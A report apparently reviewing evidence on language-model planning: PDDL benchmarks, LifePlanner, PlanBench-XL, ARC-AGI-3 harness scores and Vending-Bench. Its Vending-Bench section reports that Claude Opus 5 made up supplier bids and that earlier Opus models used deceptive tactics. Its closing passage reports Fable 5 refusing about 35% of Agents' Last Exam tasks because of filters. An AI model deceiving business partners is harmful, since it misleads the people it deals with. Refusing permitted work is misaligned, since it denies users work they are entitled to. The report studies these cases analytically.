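The four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't identify are therefore better evidence. The recognised domains contain 180 problems, so even if the model solved all of them, at least 51 of its 231 solutions came from the other four. Those 51 are hard to explain as memory of a named puzzle. However, the model might have recognised more domains than it appeared to, because Google's public interface shows only a summary of its reasoning.

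Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld problems more thoroughly when they tested Gemini 3 Pro. They rewrote them as problems about a network of nodes and links, with no mention of blocks or a table. Across three sets with 124 problems in total, the model solved 41 in this form and 43 in the usual one. It sometimes solved only one of the two versions of a problem, so the form did affect individual results. But the similar totals are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro doesn't depend on the familiar words.

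### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long. A delivery company would also care about wasted trips. Bohnet and colleagues tested this on four sets of large Blocksworld problems:

| What makes the problems harder | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest possible | LAMA, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More and taller towers, and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
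| More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Taller towers, with one block to retrieve | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

When Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan, it was usually the shortest one possible, sometimes with more than 600 steps. But it failed on nearly two thirds of the problems. (The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the last set, which doesn't match the 18 out of 50 in its appendix.)

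The last set was harder because the blocks had to go into the new tower in an order that alternated between the old towers. A planner can save steps by putting some blocks straight onto the new tower instead of on the table first. Gemini's valid plans in this set were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. On the ten smallest problems, LAMA found the shortest plan for five and Gemini for three, but LAMA's plans became much longer than Gemini's on the larger problems.

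Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini outperforms classical planners on complex problems of this kind, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. LAMA's failures within 60 seconds show that it is slow on these problems, not that it can't solve them. A simple formula like the one given earlier also gives the length of the shortest plan, so a short program written for these problems would have solved all of them immediately. LAMA can't use that shortcut because it has to work on any domain.

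A planner designed to find the shortest plan can prove that no shorter one exists, but the one in this study almost never finished within 60 seconds, so its guarantee was of little use. Gemini found many shortest plans but couldn't prove that they were the shortest, and the researchers knew they were only because they had the formula.

### Planning one action at a time

All the results so far come from models that wrote out the whole plan at once. A model might do better if it could see the result of each action before choosing the next. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, built a simulator that let Claude Haiku 4.5 work this way. The model could ask for the current state or a list of possible actions, carry out one action, or start again.

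The researchers compared this with direct planning, in which the same model wrote a complete plan and started over if a validator rejected it. They also tested Fast Downward, a planning system that includes a version of LAMA. Each method had 180 seconds per problem on 102 Blocksworld problems from past competitions.

| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
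| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | None |
| Haiku 4.5, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | About 255,000 |
| Haiku 4.5, whole plan | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | About 45,000 |

Planning step by step solved only three more problems than direct planning, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The model gave up on six problems because it wrongly or prematurely decided that no solution existed. Direct planning found a valid plan for four of those six.

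Göbel and colleagues argue that the simulator gave the wrong kind of feedback. It showed the model whether an action was allowed, but not whether the action had brought it closer to the goal. In programming, by contrast, a failing test points to something that needs fixing. The researchers propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which would test their explanation directly.

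The 180-second time limit may also have contributed. In the one case where the study reports a time, the model took between 108 and 136 seconds to find a plan of 186 actions. At that speed, it could complete roughly 250 to 310 actions within the limit, and Fast Downward's plans for many of the hardest problems were longer than that. A plan too long to carry out step by step in that time might still be short enough to write in one go.

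When both the model and Fast Downward solved a problem, the model's plan was often shorter. For one group of mid-difficulty problems, direct planning averaged 78 steps, compared with 93 for the version of Fast Downward that keeps improving its plan until time runs out. Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model remembered good solutions from its training data, since Blocksworld is widely documented. That is possible with old competition problems, but a model can also get a short plan by moving only the blocks that are in the way. Corrêa and colleagues avoided the possibility of remembered solutions by creating new problems.

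Göbel and colleagues chose Haiku 4.5, a small model, to save money, and they make no claim about frontier models. Their results show another benefit of combining methods. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems, five of which were solved by at least one of the two language-model methods.

### What a planner can guarantee

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it will always find a plan when one exists, given enough time and memory. Language models are neither sound nor complete. Running VAL on a model's answers makes up for the lack of soundness, because the user can reject every invalid plan. But if the model finds no valid plan, the user still won't know whether one exists.

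A complete planner can sometimes settle whether a plan exists by searching every reachable state. A hospital manager, for example, may need to know whether a staffing rule makes next week's rota impossible or the software just hasn't found a solution.

Language models have been poor at recognising impossible problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version of the task. The models recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts. They almost never called a solvable task impossible, so their main error was to keep proposing plans that couldn't work.

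The same study compared writing a complete plan with acting step by step. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing the whole plan first, but no combination solved more than 40% by acting step by step. Acting needn't have been any harder, because an agent could always have read the task, worked out a full plan and then carried it out. But the agents often changed things without checking the current state, and one impossible action ended the attempt, whereas Göbel's simulator let the model start again. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and small, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems.

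Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible reason why models struggle with impossible tasks. They analysed many models' answers to ACPBench Hard, a set of questions about planning problems, and found two fairly separate abilities. One is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is judging whether a goal can be reached at all, and which facts must become true at some point in every plan that reaches it. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability much more than the second. If this also holds for newer models, they could keep getting better at writing plans without getting much better at recognising when no plan exists.

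*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) reports that nearly all the models tested scored below 65%, and that the models couldn't reliably identify which actions were possible in a given state. These results may be consistent with valid plans of 500 steps, because a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, while a list of possible actions must be complete. The models tested are also older than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

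A planner's guarantee is also limited, because it covers only the rules as written. If the PDDL description of a warehouse omits the rule that a forklift needs a charged battery, the planner may return a plan that VAL accepts but the forklift can't carry out.

### Cost and the case for writing planners

Corrêa and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1 in the November 2025 version of their study. If those totals cover both the original and the obfuscated problems, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per prompt and 28 cents per valid plan, while DeepSeek-R1 cost about 4 cents per valid plan. Planning with language models has become far cheaper, since OpenAI's o1-preview cost about 42 cents per problem a year earlier on PlanBench's much smaller problems.

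LAMA still needs much less computing power. It ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs specialised chips and an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in efficiency at several orders of magnitude. Waiting times were closer. Gemini 2.5 Pro always answered within ten minutes and GPT-5 within 30 minutes, which was also LAMA's time limit. DeepSeek-R1 took longer than 30 minutes on a handful of obfuscated problems and got all of those wrong.

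When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1 in 2024, they raised concerns about accuracy, efficiency and guarantees. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results resolve much of the accuracy concern, at least on these eight domains, but the concerns about efficiency and guarantees remain. Kambhampati, a member of that team, appears not to have published a direct reply to Corrêa and colleagues.

Other planning researchers have responded. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, acknowledge that GPT-5 came close to LAMA, but they think that asking a model for one plan after another is a poor use of it. The work on one problem doesn't make the next one any cheaper. They would rather have the model write a planner once, test it and then run it without the model. They describe three ways to do this:

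- The model writes the parts of a search program, such as the code that lists possible actions and recognises the goal. An ordinary search method does the rest.
- The model translates a description in everyday language into PDDL, and an existing planner solves the problem.
- The model writes a program that carries out a general strategy, such as fetching and delivering lift passengers one at a time.

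The third approach suits domains like Miconic and Spanner, where a few lines of code could replace hundreds of calls to a model. It is less useful for a problem that needs solving only once, because writing and testing a program may take more work than checking a single plan.

Katz and colleagues accept that none of these methods is ready for realistic tasks. A program can implement the wrong strategy, and current methods for producing PDDL often miss errors of meaning, such as a missing condition. Everyday tasks may also depend on information that is missing at the start. For example, a program asked to pay back every friend who shared a meal first has to find out who they are, but standard PDDL requires a complete list of people before planning begins.

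## How well do models plan in open-ended tasks, and do developers' scores hold up there?

Unlike a PDDL problem, an everyday request doesn't list every object, rule and goal before planning begins. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user driving from the office to meet a friend. The friend wants to stop somewhere with short-legged dogs and then visit a popular lakeside sunset spot. Both places have to be open when they arrive, and the user wants to drive as little as possible.

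The model has to find venues with short-legged dogs on its own, decide what counts as popular, check opening hours and work out driving times before it can put the stops in order. If a venue has closed for good, the model has to detect that and change the plan. A model that searches and uses tools over many steps like this is called an agent.

### Separating planning from other failures

The sunset trip could fail in several ways:

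| What happens | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The agent never finds a post that mentions the dogs | Finding information |
| It searches under the wrong tag and gets nothing useful back | Using a tool |
| It finds both places and their hours, but goes to the lake first and reaches the dog café after closing time | Planning |
| It works out a good route but then enters the address of a different café | Carrying out a step |

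A test that checks only the final itinerary counts all four the same. One way to separate them is to give the model all the facts in advance, so that the test measures only planning. Another is to record every search and tool call and compare them with what the task needed.

*TravelPlanner* (2024) started much of this work. The model must plan transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day of a trip. A plan passes only if it meets the user's stated requirements, such as a budget, and eight kinds of common-sense requirement that the user doesn't state. *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024) uses the test's "sole-planning" setting, in which the model receives the travel information and only has to write the plan. If a model does much better in this setting than when it has to find the information itself, the search was a large part of its problem.

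TravelPlanner reports both the share of requirements met and the share of plans that meet all of them. The second share can be much lower than the first, as with false claims in long answers. For example, a model that meets each of eight requirements 95% of the time, independently, meets all eight in about 66% of its plans.

TravelPlanner is now mostly a point of comparison for newer tests. Dong and colleagues compare their own test with it and a dozen related ones from 2025 and 2026, most of which use tidy databases. The launch results for GPT-6 Astra don't include TravelPlanner.

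### LifePlanner

LifePlanner adds the untidy information that people use to plan a day out. It covers about 10 square kilometres of a city, with more than 3,600 places and about 200,000 posts and comments from the social network RedNote. An agent can search the map and the posts, using at most 30 tool calls per task.

The 667 tasks involve checking facts about places, finding somewhere nearby, planning a route or designing a trip. The easiest level needs one lookup, the middle level needs several and some calculation, and the hardest adds constraints and preferences that the agent must weigh against each other. To pass, an answer must meet every exact requirement, such as the right places in the right order, and its average score from three judge models must be above 0.9 out of 1 on the vaguer requirements.

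The ten models passed 89.4% of the easiest tasks on average, 57.7% of the middle ones and 40.2% of the hardest. Part of the fall is because trip design has no easy version, but without trips the average at the hardest level is still only about 48%. The 40.2% average includes some small models. The table shows how several models did at the hardest level, and its last column is calculated from the paper's results for each type of task.

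| Model | Facts about places | Trip design | All hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 89% | 26% | 50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 94% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 29% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 14% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 3% | 12% |

This level has only 136 tasks, so a gap of less than about nine points between two models could easily be due to chance. None of the models is among the best as of December 2026.

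Dong and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to incomplete searching, imprecise tool use and a failure to combine constraints, rather than to hallucination. At the hardest level, the agents found only 65% of the information they needed on average, but the judges gave them 86% for reporting faithfully what they found. In one failed run, an agent kept searching under the wrong tag until it had used all its tool calls, which is not clearly a planning failure. In a clearer case of poor planning, an agent had the information it needed but chose the shortest route and ignored the shops' closing times.

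The scores don't completely separate searching from planning. The score for visiting places in the right order is multiplied by a measure of how well the agent's places match the correct ones, so an agent that finds two of four places, adds no wrong ones and puts those two in perfect order scores 50% for order. Poor searching therefore partly explains the low average order score of 45% at the hardest level. Giving the models all the relevant posts, as in TravelPlanner's sole-planning setting, would show how much of the problem is planning.

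The researchers also argue that larger models aren't enough to close the gap, partly because GPT-5.4 had a lower overall average than Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. But the paper's overall averages don't match its results for individual task types, in which GPT-5.4 passed 471 of the 667 tasks and Qwen3.5-27B passed 463. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way.

Judging plans written in ordinary language is also less reliable than running a validator. Two of LifePlanner's three judges, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, are among the models it tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that when GPT-5-mini judged the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times, the success rate varied by 6.8 points on average across seven kinds of task, and by 12 points for one of them. LifePlanner limits this unreliability by using judges only for requirements that a program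 can't check, and by choosing judges whose scores were close to people's on 100 difficult cases. Answer keys can be wrong too, and the same paper reports errors in the key to Natural Plan, a Google test of trip and calendar planning.

### PlanBench-XL

Company software may offer thousands of tools, too many to describe to a model at once. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can plan when it sees only the tools it searches for. The test, which comes from a different team than PlanBench, has 327 shopping tasks and 1,665 tools, and each search returns at most 30 tools.

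Suppose a customer gives only a name and asks whether a refund has gone through. One tool reports refunds but needs an order number. The agent might search forwards for tools that accept a name and backwards for tools that produce an order number, until the two searches meet. Tasks in the test need at least five tool calls. All the values are invented, so the agent can't answer from memory.

| Model | Correct | Average turns | Invalid tool calls |
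|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63% | 31 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52% | 58 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 23 | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 19 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3% | 11 | 52% |

GPT-5.4-Mini scored 3%, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, for example because the inputs didn't fit the tool, so its score is weak evidence about whether it can plan. Four other small models scored below 3%. The team tested no Claude model.

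In a harder version, Liu and colleagues disabled some of the tools but always left at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. The most harmful faults were silent ones, in which a tool returned a plausible but wrong value instead of an error message. When a refund tool did this, agents used the wrong value in 42% of cases, and every later step then depended on it. They never used an error message as a value in a later step. Prompting agents to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times, raised most models' accuracy by less than five percentage points.

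To find out why agents failed, the team checked whether each tool call produced something that a valid solution needed. It did this for four models, not including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most common pattern was that an agent made some progress, then took a useless step and never made progress again. This accounted for 72% of GPT-5.4's failures. In 78% of cases, the agent taking the useless step had already found at least one tool that would have helped.

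That 78% is good evidence that finding tools wasn't the main obstacle. The agents had suitable tools but didn't choose them, which is much closer to a planning failure. Memory may also have contributed, because in 45% of cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier. But in 43% of cases after an agent had gone off course, useful tools came up again in recent searches, and the agents often still didn't choose them.

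The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failures by saying that it couldn't find the answer, although the instructions said that every task had one. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 82% of its failures. GPT-5.4's caution is surprising, because on AA-Omniscience it gave a wrong answer to about 89% of the questions it didn't get right. A model's tendency to guess on short factual questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when it fails a long task.

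### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, goes further and doesn't tell the model what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or other text. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win, over several levels that get harder. The designers list four abilities that the games require, but the test doesn't score them separately: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and "planning and execution".

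It does penalise trial and error. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²,

with a cap so that one very fast level can't distort the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. The designers say that humans can solve every game, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person would score 100%.

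The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score but also reports one of 62.7%. ARC Prize measured both on the same private games but used a different harness (the software that connects the model to the test) for each.

With the Standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses conversations that grow too long to fit. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and that the changes don't target this test.

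| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter, cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

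The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Standard harness also costs more at every setting, probably because the model has to repeat reasoning that it didn't write down. Even the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, assuming the private set still has 55 games, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

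The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the gap as a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim. But the Provider Adapter only gives Astra access to its own earlier reasoning, with no hints about the games. ARC Prize had earlier tested a harness whose designers knew some of the public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's near-perfect score across the private games is much harder to attribute to outside help.

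The 99.9% therefore measures Astra with the memory features OpenAI built for it, and the 62.7% measures it when it has to rely on its own notes. OpenAI's launch table lists the 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its footnote about the harness covers only Astra. If the other two scores came from the Standard harness, as seems likely, the fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%. That is still about twice Opus 5's score, but the table makes the lead look much larger. Opus 5 might also do better with its own developer's memory features.

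The results also help separate planning from memory. The games are the same under both harnesses, so Astra's lower score with the Standard one can't mean that it is incapable of the planning they require. It more likely lost information it needed. Its notes contained explicit plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to parts of a puzzle. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even after solving a game. This suggests that learning the rules is the harder part.

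ARC Prize notes that the games are tightly limited. Their rules are fixed and the same action always has the same effect, so they don't test whether a plan still works when a delivery is late or a supplier is dishonest.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests open-ended planning by having a model run a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) explains that each part of the job is simple, so the test mainly measures whether an agent stays coherent over long periods. Early results support this. The Decoder reported that agents often failed after wrongly believing that an order had arrived, and then got stuck in loops or abandoned the job.

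In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with refunds, late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. It can see only about 69,000 tokens of the conversation at a time, but can write notes and set reminders. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

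In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 on Vending-Bench 2 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. That estimate is a calculation, not a human player's result, so it shows that models could improve a lot but not how far they are behind people.

Anthropic's own figures for Fable 5 are modest. Its best final balance was $5,680, according to Agentpedia's summary of the system card, which is too close to the older Opus 4.8's $5,787 for the difference to mean much. Anthropic's correction changed Fable 5's best setting from maximum to high effort. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 also did better at high effort than at maximum. At maximum effort it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its conversation had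 to be condensed more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost more information as a result. If so, the lower balance at maximum effort reflects a memory failure rather than poor planning, as with Astra and the Standard harness.

A higher balance may not come from better planning either. Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in August 2026, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model made up supplier bids. It was also competing against other businesses, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier balances. Andon Labs had found deceptive tactics in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 too, and reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less.

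A simple program is a useful baseline for open-ended tasks, much as classical planners are for formal problems. *AutoVend* (2026) tests how well an agent can use one warehouse to stock 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules, so a model that can keep track of a business for a year can still plan worse than a simple program.

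### Is success on a long task evidence of planning?

Developers report few tests of planning itself. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no test labelled as planning, though ARC-AGI-3 comes closest. The table also includes long practical tasks, such as AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4%, and OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where it scored 72.6%. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports results on Vending-Bench and Toolathlon, a test of work with many software tools. Fable 5 completed 61.7% of Toolathlon tasks in about 20 turns on average, while Opus 4.8 completed 59.9% in about 25. Fable 5 may have needed fewer turns because it planned better or just because it made fewer mistakes with the tools.

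Success on a long task is good evidence of planning only if the task can't be done by taking the obvious next step each time. Filling in a form with 200 fields takes many steps but almost no planning. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence because its designers rejected levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts, and because wasted actions lower the score. Astra could hardly have beaten the human baseline on nearly every level without planning several moves ahead.

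A failure is harder to interpret, because any of the four problems in the sunset example, or something outside the model's control, could have caused it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks because of the filters described earlier, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Before the evaluators could compare Fable 5 with other models, they had to separately score the tasks it completed without Opus 4.8.
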